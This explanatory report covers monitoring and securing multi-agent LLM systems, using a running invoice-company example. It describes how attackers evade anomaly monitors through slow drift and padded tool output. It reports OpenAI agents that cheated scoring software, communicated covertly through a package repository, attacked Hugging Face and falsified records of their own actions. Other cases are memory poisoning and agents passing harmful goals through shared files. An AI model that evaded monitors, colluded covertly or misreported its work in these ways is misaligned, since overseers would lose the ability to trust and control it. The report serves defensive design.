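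To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers ran 100 simulations each of no attack, an attack that built up over 100 rounds, and one that built up over 800. They used a simple program in place of the language model because hundreds of runs with a real one would have cost too much. The faster attack produced clear peaks in the alarm rate with limits at two, three and five deviations. The slower attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack when the limits were at five deviations.

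The same pattern appeared in much larger simulations, which also used the stand-in. In one, 100 hostile agents in a network of 100,000 planted their phrase in the memories of 57 per cent of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. In some other configurations, though, the alarm rate rose by 40 to 80 per cent.

Helm and colleagues call the underlying problem a trade-off between learning and security. A fixed baseline raises alarms when an agent learns legitimately, while a moving one misses an attacker who acts slowly enough. They prove both weaknesses under stated assumptions and conjecture that no monitor can avoid the trade-off against every attacker. One assumption is that normal measurements are independent and keep the same distribution, but they concede that this was not true even in their own simulation. Their argument about the moving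 baseline is still convincing because it relies mainly on the baseline being built from recent data.

The chart tracks the whole system and does not show which agent caused a shift. Separate charts for each agent might show this, but Helm and colleagues expect them to face the same trade-off and to produce extra false alarms because there are many of them. Helm and colleagues also fitted their measurements using all the rounds, including later ones, which a live monitor could not do. It would need a reference period, and a hostile agent could already be active during that period.

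Some slow attacks are easier to catch by adding up small deviations. Suppose Payments prepares 46 transfers every day, which is one deviation above its fixed average and well inside the limits. The CUSUM method subtracts an allowance, such as half a deviation, from each day's excess and keeps a running total. The total grows by about half a deviation a day and passes a limit of 4 on about the ninth day. CUSUM also adds up honest growth if the average is fixed, and an attacker can stay below the allowance if the average moves with recent activity. Helm and colleagues suggest that running CUSUM alongside an ordinary moving chart may still leave attackers fewer ways to avoid both.

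The practical course for the invoice company is to use a moving baseline for daily alarms and keep a fixed one for comparison. Every quarter, the owner of Payments can check whether business records, such as the number of new suppliers, explain the gap between the two. If they do, the owner approves a new fixed baseline.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs and one is harmful. The monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it produces these results:

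| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful run | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9,999 harmless runs | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |

Only one of about 101 alarms is true. This is known as the base-rate problem. Detecting every harmful run instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change this proportion, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half the alarms true.

Checking many features causes a similar problem. If a company has 200 agents with ten features each, it makes 2,000 comparisons a day. A normally distributed feature falls outside three-deviation limits 0.27 per cent of the time, so the company should expect 2,000 × 0.0027 = 5.4 false alarms a day when nothing is wrong. If the features rise and fall together, the average number of false alarms stays the same but they arrive in clusters.

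Short histories make this worse because they give poor estimates of the average and the spread. A formula in Helm and colleagues' paper implies that limits based on 20 days of data produce false alarms about 0.9 per cent of the time, which would mean about 17 a day for the same 200 agents. Widening the limits to four deviations would reduce false alarms but let more real attacks pass.

Whether five false alarms a day is too many depends on what each one triggers. *Detecting Shadow AI* says a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes, but warns that software that keeps interrupting people who did nothing wrong will lose their trust within a day. The invoice company could send ordinary alarms to a list that somebody reads each afternoon, and automatically stop a transfer only when the score is high and the money is going to a new account.

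### How detectors of hijacked agents perform

The base-rate problem is often hard to see in published tests. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of software meant to detect hijacked or abnormal agents from their logs. In the evaluations that mixed normal and abnormal cases, between 16 and 86 per cent of cases were abnormal. None of the eleven tested the effect of changing that share.

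Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests of several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent runs, and calculated the results assuming that 2 per cent of runs are hijacked. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Ranking score | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that are true |
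|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls | 0.83 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| The same features and the tools called | 0.88 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| The same features and the order of tool calls | 0.94 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| A language model's judgement of each action | 0.86 | 85% | 22% | 7% |

The second detector ranks runs fairly well but raises about 12 false alarms for every true one. If all the harmless runs were ordinary, 12 per cent of its alarms would be true, compared with 4 per cent if they were all deliberately difficult.

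Unfamiliar tools also weakened the detector that used the order of calls. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, its ranking score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 and it flagged 74 per cent of harmless runs. The purely behavioural detector does not look at tool names, so it stayed at 0.83 and went from the worst of the three trained detectors to the best. The order of the detectors had already changed when about half the tool calls involved hidden names. Hiding some names at random during training largely solved the false alarms. A company that gives its agents new tools should therefore expect to recheck its limits, even if the model stays the same.

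The trained detectors' ranking scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.52 on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. The language model scored 0.93, perhaps because it judged whether each action served the user's request instead of relying on patterns in one collection of runs. It still produced many false alarms. At a 2 per cent attack rate, about 10 per cent of its alarms on AgentDojo would be true with Llama 3.3 70B and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the second figure is uncertain because AgentDojo included only 392 harmless runs.

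An attacker can also exploit a badly chosen feature. The behavioural detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, because hijacked runs in AgentDrift tended to have shorter texts. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the second detector caught 3 per cent of hijacked runs, down from 77 per cent. They did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked an agent. The invoice company should prefer features that an outsider cannot easily change, such as the account that receives the money.

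TraceAegis looks much better in its developers' own tests. It learns from normal runs which tools an agent calls, in what order and under what conditions, then flags runs that break that order or those conditions. Liu and colleagues tested it on a medical triage agent and a procurement agent. For each agent, they created 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, some with an unfamiliar sequence of actions and some with a familiar sequence that made no sense for the task. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3 per cent of the abnormal medical runs, and 96.7 per cent of its alarms were correct.

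According to Abbasi and colleagues, about half the runs in that test were abnormal. The published figures imply about 10 false alarms among 300 normal runs, a rate of 3.3 per cent. If both error rates stayed the same in ordinary use, the share of true alarms would fall as abnormal runs became rarer:

| Abnormal runs | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| One in two | 97% |
| One in 50 | 37% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.3% |

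For the procurement agent, which is closer to the invoice system, the figures imply about 21 false alarms among 300 normal runs. If one run in 50 were abnormal, only about 21 per cent of alarms would be true. That is better than most of the results Abbasi and colleagues obtained on AgentDrift, but they did not test TraceAegis, and the two sets of runs are too different for a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues did not test TraceAegis on unfamiliar tools.

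Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis inside a technology company, where testers disrupted the normal sequence of a working agent's actions. It detected 132 of 140 such cases. They call this an accuracy of 94.3 per cent, but the figure counts only attacks, so it doesn't show how many normal runs the system would have flagged at that company.

Specific rules for known frauds can supplement a baseline. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, favoured anomaly detection for new threats. But they reported that in cybersecurity, hand-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better than automatic flags for unusual behaviour. The invoice company could hold every payment to a bank account that changed in the past week until somebody phones the supplier. This rule would catch the fraudulent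 invoice of 4,800 euros on a day when Payments prepared exactly 40 transfers.

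## When agents with separate policies share resources

Each agent in the invoice system now has its own identifier, policy, audit trail and baseline. But the four agents still share a database, a rented language model and a bank account. Information, mistakes and delays can pass from one agent to another through anything they share, even if every policy is correct.

### Making an inventory

The company can list everything each agent is able to read, change or use up, then mark whatever appears on more than one list.

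| Shared resource | In the invoice system | What can pass between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that agents save for later tasks | A false note that another agent relies on |
| Files and databases | Invoice and supplier records | Confidential data, or a wrong bank account |
| Caches | Stored copies of web pages and software packages | An outdated copy, or a message |
| Tools | The mail server and the transfer service | Delays, or a changed setting |
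| Language model | One vendor's model behind all four agents | A change in behaviour after an update |
| Spending limits | The budget for a payment run, the daily allowance of model calls | One agent's spending leaves less for the others |
| Policies and logs | The stores that hold the rules and audit trails | A loosened rule, or private data in a log entry |

The policy and log stores are easy to overlook. An agent that can write to the policy store could widen every agent's permissions, so no agent should have write access to it. Limits on who may read the logs have to cover agents too, such as a troubleshooting agent that reads all four trails.

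According to *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that share a memory face the usual problems of several computers working on the same data. The company has to control who may read each entry, keep changes in order and make sure agents see the latest version.

### A path that no single policy forbids

Suppose suppliers often ask when the company will pay them. The company adds rule P3, which lets Payments write a note on an invoice after paying it, and rule I4, which lets Intake read invoice records to answer such questions. The bank's confirmation of each transfer includes the company's account number and balance, and Payments copies the whole confirmation into its note. A fraudster posing as the supplier then asks about the invoice, and Intake pastes the note into its reply. The fraudster now has the company's account number and balance, even though Payments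 is not allowed to send email and Intake is not allowed to see bank confirmations.

A reviewer who reads the policies one at a time will probably miss this. It is easier to find if the company draws its permissions as a graph:

1. Draw a point for each agent, each store and each outside party.
2. For every permission to read, draw an arrow from the store to the agent.
3. For every permission to write or send, draw an arrow from the agent to the store or recipient.
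4. Start at the confidential data and follow the arrows to everything they reach.

Here the search finds a path from the bank's confirmation to the outside world:

```
Transfer service  →  Payments          (confirmation of a transfer)
Payments          →  Invoice records   (rule P3)
Invoice records   →  Intake            (rule I4)
Intake            →  Outside email     (rule I2)
```

Removing any one arrow breaks the path. The least disruptive change is to narrow P3 so that Payments can write only the date and amount, which still lets Intake answer the supplier.

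The company should also follow the arrows inwards from outside sources. One path leads from a stranger's email through Intake, the supplier records and Payments to the transfer service. This is the route the fraudulent invoice took. The company cannot remove it, because suppliers must be able to send invoices, but it can add a check before accepting new bank details.

A path in the graph shows only that information could travel along it. If the graph shows the whole database as one point, almost every agent can reach every other, and the search is of little use. Showing the payment date, the notes and the bank account as separate points gives more useful results, but somebody has to keep the larger graph up to date.

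Financial firms faced the same problem with human analysts. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised the practice that an analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitor. Each company's files form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a group. An analyst may open any one dataset in a group, but may not then open the others in that group.

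Brewer and Nash show that restricting what each user may read is not enough. Suppose User A may read files on Oil Company A and on a bank, while User B may read files on Oil Company B and on the same bank. If User A copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, User B can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a dataset only if the user cannot read any other company's data, except data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports a major flaw in their original proof, but the copying example does not depend on that proof.

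The write rule would be too strict for the invoice system if applied literally. If bank confirmations and invoice records were treated as datasets from two different companies, Payments could read both but write to neither, so it could not even record the date of a payment.

Brewer and Nash also attach the reading history to the analyst, who could otherwise open a competitor's files by using a second program. With agents, a new copy of Payments with an empty context starts without the information the previous copy read, but it can retrieve that information if both use the same saved memory. The company should therefore attach the reading history to the memory as well as to the agent.

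An agent that serves several people can also leak data without any database, as the chief financial officer's agent could in a group chat. Reid and colleagues cite tests of meeting summaries in which agents leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. One remedy is to give the agent placeholders instead of real values. Payments would write "[balance]" in its note, and trusted software would check whether the recipient may see the balance before filling it in.

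### Channels missing from the graph

The graph contains only the channels its author knows about. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass a customer's data to anyone else. He found that a program can leak data in three ways. It can leave the data in storage that another program reads, hide it in a legitimate output, or send it through a covert channel, which is a channel not meant to carry information.

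Lampson's example of a legitimate output is the bill for the program's services. The program could encode data in the amount. In the invoice system, every bank transfer carries a line of reference text that the supplier can read. Payments has no permission to send email, but it could put confidential data in that line. Lampson's solution is to let the customer determine what goes into such outputs. The company could do this by having the transfer service, instead of Payments, fill in the invoice number.

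Lampson's example of a covert channel is a program that varies its load on the computer so that another program can read a message from the changes in speed. He considered banning a confined program from calling any other program, but called this "quite impractical". He proposed instead that any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. So for the invoice company, restricting Payments achieves little if Intake can read everything Payments writes and is free to pass it on.

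Lampson accepted that limiting how much a covert channel can carry may take fewer resources than closing it. That seems sensible for the invoice company, because a single reference line can reveal a whole account number, while a signal hidden in the timing of transfers would be slow and unreliable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated through an internal package repository, a store of ready-made programs that OpenAI had not intended for communication. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work in isolation, but they all installed software from that repository.

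Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents communicated through the repository. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. As they understand it, the repository's design does not explicitly isolate users from one another, and agents could leave messages with only the minimal permissions for installing software.

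Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks because of unintended flaws in the exercises, and they looked for ways to cheat the scoring software. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. About 700 later attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the scoring software worked. They ran their own code on its servers and moved further into its systems. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time.

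At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications found were small tests, but the examination could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion or of messages between agents, so the figure is not a rate for its agents in general.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Small parts of most transcripts were missing, and some communication took place elsewhere. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its work and expect they missed others. OpenAI could remove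 non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text.

The investigators had a copy of the messages, so the evidence that the agents communicated is strong. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain because it depends more on summaries written by an AI model.

An inventory of business data alone would have missed this repository, so the company should also list the services its agents use to install software, store temporary files and fetch web pages. Agents can use public services in the same way. Import AI (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, which were only supposed to read the web, made about 18,000 posts on an obscure wiki.

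### False facts in shared memory

Agents can also spread a false belief through a shared store without any attacker. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage, agents with their own computers and memories pursue open-ended goals. In mid-2025, four of these agents, built on models from different companies, were organising a gathering in San Francisco.

One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one named after the list. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. All four agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them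 the list had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

Reid and colleagues say the search ended when a human stepped in, whereas AI Village says it ended when the agents recognised that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues also say the file system spread the belief without any message. But o3 had told Sonnet about the list, the agents shared a group chat, and AI Village says they tended to save one another's claims in their own memories. The case shows how long a false belief can last among agents that share storage, but not how much the file contributed to its spread.

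Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* suggests why such beliefs persist. Agents save summaries of their work and later summarise those summaries. Eventually only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as fact. In the invoice system, Intake might create a blank record for a company mentioned in an email, planning to fill it in later. Matching could then take the record as evidence that the company is an established supplier.

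An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent can then retrieve that memory repeatedly during harmless tasks. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but would make the agent send the customer's payment details to an attacker. The wording doesn't reveal which memory is to blame. The direct test is to neutralise one memory at a time and replay the rest of the task, but five memories require five replays, which is too slow for an agent at work. Pan and colleagues therefore run such replays in advance and train a model to estimate the results.

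A false entry in an agent's memory can do wider damage when agents share that memory, because every agent that uses it may retrieve the entry. Closing the shared memory may not stop agents from passing on harmful content. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, which the agents could save for a later agent to pursue, even one that used a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

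### Two policies for one record

Suppose the company keeps supplier emails in one store. Intake's policy requires it to delete each email after 30 days to limit how much personal data the company holds. Matching's policy requires it to keep any email that supports an approved invoice for 90 days, in case of a dispute. If an email supporting an approved invoice arrives on 1 September and Intake deletes it on 1 October, Matching has broken its own policy without taking any action.

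From day 30 to day 90, no action satisfies both policies, because keeping the email breaks one rule and deleting it breaks the other. When two policies disagree about who may read a record, the software can admit only the readers that both allow, but there is no equivalent stricter option here. Letting a prohibition override a permission does not help either, since both rules impose duties.

A person has to decide, preferably before the agents start work. For each shared record, the company can list every agent's rules on creating, reading, changing, keeping and deleting it, and look for rules that cannot both be followed. It can then replace the two agents' rules with one rule attached to the record. Alternatively, it can split the record, as in the audit trail, and keep only the invoice number, the amount and a hash of the email after day 30. This works only if the company can settle disputes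 without the original text.

If a conflict appears while the agents are running, the software should hold the deletion and alert the owner, because deletion is irreversible. A legal deadline may limit how long the deletion can wait. The deletion also has to cover copies, such as a passage from the email that Matching saved in its notes.

### Two instances spending the same money

Suppose a payment run has 10,000 euros left, and two instances of Payments each have two invoices of 3,000 euros to pay.

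| Time | payments:01 | payments:02 | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the balance | Reads the balance | 10,000 euros |
| 10:00:20 | Prepares two transfers and records 4,000 euros left | Still working | 4,000 euros |
| 10:00:25 | Finished | Prepares two transfers and records 4,000 euros left | 4,000 euros |

The instances have spent 12,000 euros and the record shows 4,000 still available, although each instance stayed within the limit it saw. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of error as one in which two agents read the same version of some data, each works out a change, and both save their changes without rereading the data after the first save. The risk grows with the time between reading and saving, which can be many seconds when a language model is deciding what to do.

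*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 software projects, dating from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overspent their budgets for model calls. In 11 of the cases, agents spent from a shared budget at the same time. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs in independently built software but not how common it is. In a test of such a shared budget, agents overspent in all 30 runs without proper controls, and in none of 30 runs with a correctly locked budget or either of two other controls.

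A lock makes the check and the deduction a single step that no other instance can interrupt. The transfer takes longer, so it is safer to reserve the money first. If payments:01 reserves 6,000 euros before it starts, payments:02 finds only 4,000 available, enough for one of its invoices. The software records the reserved money as spent when the transfers succeed, and releases it if payments:01 crashes first. Requiring each instance to reserve an invoice before preparing a transfer would also prevent two instances from paying the same invoice.

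Reserving money for an invoice is easy because the sum is known, but the cost of a model call is uncertain until the model finishes its answer. Khan reports that a cautious default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money. A more precise method reserves close to the actual cost but delays each call by about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

*CoAgent* (2026) points out that under a standard database method, an agent would keep data locked until it finished its task, blocking every other agent that needed it. A common alternative gives each agent a snapshot, a fixed view of the data, and rejects its changes if another agent has changed the same record in the meantime.

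*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compared locks, snapshots and no control in 900 sessions with GPT-4o. In three of 100 sessions on one task, snapshots failed to prevent a decision based on old information. One agent wrote a support ticket and then corrected it, but a second agent read the first version and passed its decision to a third. The second agent had saved nothing, so the software had nothing to check. Matching could make the same mistake if it approved an invoice by message while Intake was correcting the sum, which is a good reason to record approvals in the database. The study recommends locks when wasted model work would be a greater loss than the collaboration that locks prevent.

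### When one agent changes another's baseline

Suppose Orchestrator starts a helper to search ten years of old invoices, and by noon the helper has used most of the company's daily allowance of model calls. Payments can prepare only 15 transfers instead of its usual 40:

```
(15 − 40) / 6 = −4.2 standard deviations
```

The monitoring software raises an alarm about Payments, although the cause is Orchestrator's helper. Intake and Matching also slow down and may set off more alarms. A reviewer who checks each agent separately could spend the afternoon investigating the same cause several times, while a real attack on Payments could be mistaken for part of the slowdown.

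A shared model update can likewise shift several baselines on the same day, though the agents may change in different ways. The log entries already record the model version, so the company should also log the load on shared services and show both to whoever reviews an alarm. The company can also give each agent its own share of the model calls. This would stop Orchestrator's helper from using up the calls Payments needs, but part of the allowance would go unused whenever an agent had little to do.

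### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Leaks, spreading errors | Copies go out of date, and somebody has to merge them |
| Labels that follow data | Leaks, untrusted information | They block some legitimate work |
| One owner per object | Conflicting changes | Other agents have to go through the owner |
| Provenance marks | False facts, investigations | They prevent nothing unless a rule uses them |
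| Locks and reservations | Simultaneous use | Waiting, and money that sits idle |

Separate copies suit memory best, because agents rarely need to read all of one another's notes. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, keeps memory private unless somebody explicitly authorises sharing, and keeps a separate audit trail of each agent's access to shared entries. If the company prefers one store, it can divide that store by owner. The survey of memory security describes tests with invented users in which one user's saved data appeared in another's results. Dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner could block this.

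It is harder to give each agent its own copy of the invoice records, because the agents need to see one another's work. *CoAgent* warns that if each agent changes its own copy and the software merges the copies at the end, the agents may get a result they could never have reached by working one at a time.

With labels, each piece of data carries its restrictions wherever it goes. *APPA* (2026) gives every item a set of permitted readers, *R*, and a level of trust, *t*. When an agent combines two items, the result gets this label:

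```
(R, t) combined with (R′, t′)  =  (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))
```

Only readers permitted to see both items may see the result, and its trust is that of the less trusted item. Suppose Payments writes a note based on a bank confirmation and a supplier's email:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bank confirmation | Payments, Ms Mendes | 3 |
| Supplier's email | Intake, Matching, Payments, Ms Mendes | 1 |
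| Note based on both | Payments, Ms Mendes | 1 |

Intake can't read the note, so it can't email the company's balance to a fraudster, but it also can't tell an honest supplier the payment date. The software has to assume, as FORGE does, that a model's output depends on everything the model read, because nobody can yet reliably trace what actually influenced it, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Over time, fewer agents can read what the others write. The company can ease this by having ordinary software, not a model, copy the payment date into a field that Intake may read.

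Labels also have to persist after the task ends. Otherwise, an agent could save a stranger's claim in one run and retrieve it in a later one with no warning attached. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that one leading system erases labels at the end of each run, and proposes storing them with the memory entry.

Giving each object one owner prevents two agents from overwriting each other's changes. According to *S-Bus*, the popular agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no such ownership for shared text, so a company has to add it. *CoAgent* argues that agents often plan as they work, so nobody can know in advance what each will need to change. In the invoice system, however, the company largely knows this, so Intake can own the supplier's details, Matching the approval and Payments the payment status. But ownership doesn't ensure that entries are correct, so Intake could still record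 a fraudster's bank account.

Provenance marks help with that problem by recording where an entry came from and what evidence supports it. Reid and colleagues suggest that such marks would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real list. They recommend instructing agents to give more weight to verified entries, but an agent may ignore that instruction. For bank details, the company can instead require verification in the Payments policy. Intake would mark a new account "from email, unconfirmed", and the enforcement point would refuse any transfer to it until an employee had phoned the supplier and changed the mark.

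## Harms that separate baselines can miss

Separate baselines can describe how often Intake edits bank details and how often Payments prepares large transfers, but not how often the two happen together. Statisticians call each agent's own pattern a marginal distribution and the pattern across agents a joint distribution, and the marginal distributions do not determine the joint one.

Say Intake edits a supplier's bank details in 10 per cent of working hours, and Payments prepares a large transfer in 10 per cent. Over 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days, each event occurs in 24 of them. The same two baselines fit three very different periods:

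| | Unrelated events (average) | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with an edit | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Hours with a large transfer | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Hours with both | 2.4 | 24 | 0 |
| Hours with neither | 194.4 | 216 | 192 |

If the events are unrelated, the expected number of coincidences is 240 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.4. A fraudster who controls Intake could time its edits so that every large transfer goes to a new account. That produces 24 coincidences, but each agent's rate is still 10 per cent, so neither the two risk scores nor their sum changes.

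In general, if two agents' events occur in shares *a* and *b* of all hours, the share of hours with both can be anything in this range:

```
max(0, a + b − 1)   ≤   share with both   ≤   min(a, b)
```

Here the range is 0 to 10 per cent. A longer reference period would give better estimates of *a* and *b* but would not narrow this range.

Finding 24 coincidences where chance would give two or three is a good reason to investigate, and someone looking at only one agent's rate would not see them. The coincidences don't prove fraud, because both events also become more common when the company takes on new suppliers, whose bank details it has to record before it pays them.

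### Secure components in an insecure system

Computer scientists found a related problem when they tried to build secure systems from secure components. One property they wanted was noninterference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on anything an unauthorised observer can see. Noninterference may not survive when two systems are connected, a problem McCullough (1988) examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that it does survive if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output comes back to affect that component. They also gave a method for preserving noninterference when there is feedback.

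The problem also affects a weaker condition that practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce. This condition allows a program to leak information by going silent because of a secret, since an observer may not be able to tell a stopped program from a slow one. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

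Suppose a company has secretly decided whether to renew a supplier's contract. One agent sends the supplier the word "noted" if the answer is yes and otherwise sends nothing. Another sends "received" if the answer is no and otherwise sends nothing. If the supplier could hear from only one agent, it would see either a fixed word or a silence that might end at any moment. Because it can hear from both, it learns the decision from whichever word arrives.

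These results concern what information can flow, while the 24 coincidences concern how often events occur together, so one does not prove the other. In both cases, though, a company can check every part and still be wrong about the whole system. Some properties do hold for a combined system if they hold for every part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one such property, restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. A company would struggle to prove a property like this for a language model, but it has a better chance with the ordinary software that carries data between agents.

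### Permitted answers that reveal a secret

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret by asking several agents for facts that each is allowed to share. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a business where separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Their combined answers show that a customer called John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. He is therefore probably checking himself for heart trouble, though none of the agents held that information.

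Patil and colleagues measured the risk in 119 invented scenarios. Each defending agent had a table that was harmless by itself. An attacking agent, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned the defenders one at a time and tried to combine their answers. The researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are close to an upper limit, and an attacker without a plan would probably do worse. They also included harmless tasks that required combining answers, to measure how much legitimate work each defence prevented.

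The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the attacker learned nothing about the secret, then the percentage of legitimate tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons step by step about its own data | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| It also knows which combinations are sensitive and what people have asked before | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
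| It also estimates what the questioner already knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Agents share their histories of questions and answers, and any one can block a reply | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

A cautious enough agent could stop most attacks on its own, but it also refused many legitimate questions. With Qwen and Gemini, agents that shared histories stopped slightly fewer attacks than this but let through considerably more legitimate work. This makes sense, because an agent that can't see what the others have disclosed has to treat any piece of information as if it might be the last one an attacker needs. With GPT-5, sharing histories made little difference.

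The defenders that worked alone knew something about the whole system, because somebody had told them which combinations were sensitive. In another version, a single defender voted several times on each question and blocked the reply if any vote was against it. For Qwen, this did about as well as sharing on the combined measure of attacks blocked and tasks completed (78.7 against 78.4 per cent). The case for sharing is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, at least for blocking.

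Baselines are even less likely to catch this kind of attack. An attacker may need to ask each agent only one question, so no agent's message volume changes noticeably, and each question is of a kind the agent answers every day.

### Errors passed along a chain

Agents can each complete an ordinary task and together prepare the wrong payment. Suppose a supplier in Stockholm sends an invoice for 4,000 kronor, which is worth a few hundred euros. The Intake agent records the number but not the currency. The Matching agent finds a purchase order for 4,000 and approves the invoice, and the Payments agent prepares a transfer of 4,000 euros.

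Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which each agent accepts the previous one's error as valid input. They cite an experiment by Barrak with three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

That small fraction matters for monitoring. Imagine that Payments handles 40 invoices a day, Intake misrecords 2 per cent of them and Matching catches one error in ten. A model update then doubles Intake's error rate:

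| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by Intake per day | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Errors Matching catches per day | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Wrong payments per day | 0.72 | 1.44 |

The number of wrong payments has doubled. The only change in Matching's own record is about one extra rejection every 12 working days, which would take months to distinguish from chance. Intake's record may show no change, because Intake processes the same number of emails as before and doesn't log its mistakes as mistakes.

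Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, add that a person may be unable to see the chain either. A dashboard can show the tools each agent called without showing the whole sequence. An AI model generated their catalogue of threats and an expert reviewed it, so it is useful as a list of threats to check for, but not as evidence of how often they occur.

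Strict interfaces can eliminate some of these errors. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, empty fields for airport and cabin class would have stopped the booking until somebody asked for those details. According to Reid and colleagues, GitHub's engineers blamed failures like this on "missing structure, not model capability".

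A compulsory currency field would have saved the invoice company's money in the same way. But a form can only check that a value is present and has the right format. A fraudster's account number can have the same format as the supplier's, and a model that must enter a currency may guess one. The nonexistent mailing list in the AI Village, where agents worked with real tools outside a simulation, had a valid file name that would have passed a format check.

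### Agents that make the same mistake

A company worried about Matching's errors might run three matching agents and approve an invoice only if at least two agree. How much this helps depends on something that none of their individual records shows. Let each agent wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad invoices:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each agent | 10% | 10% |
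| Bad invoices that all three approve | 0.1% | 10% |
| Bad invoices that a majority approves | 2.8% | 10% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so three separate baselines cannot distinguish a useful vote from a useless one. The same problem arose with the 24 coincidences, which involved edits and transfers rather than errors.

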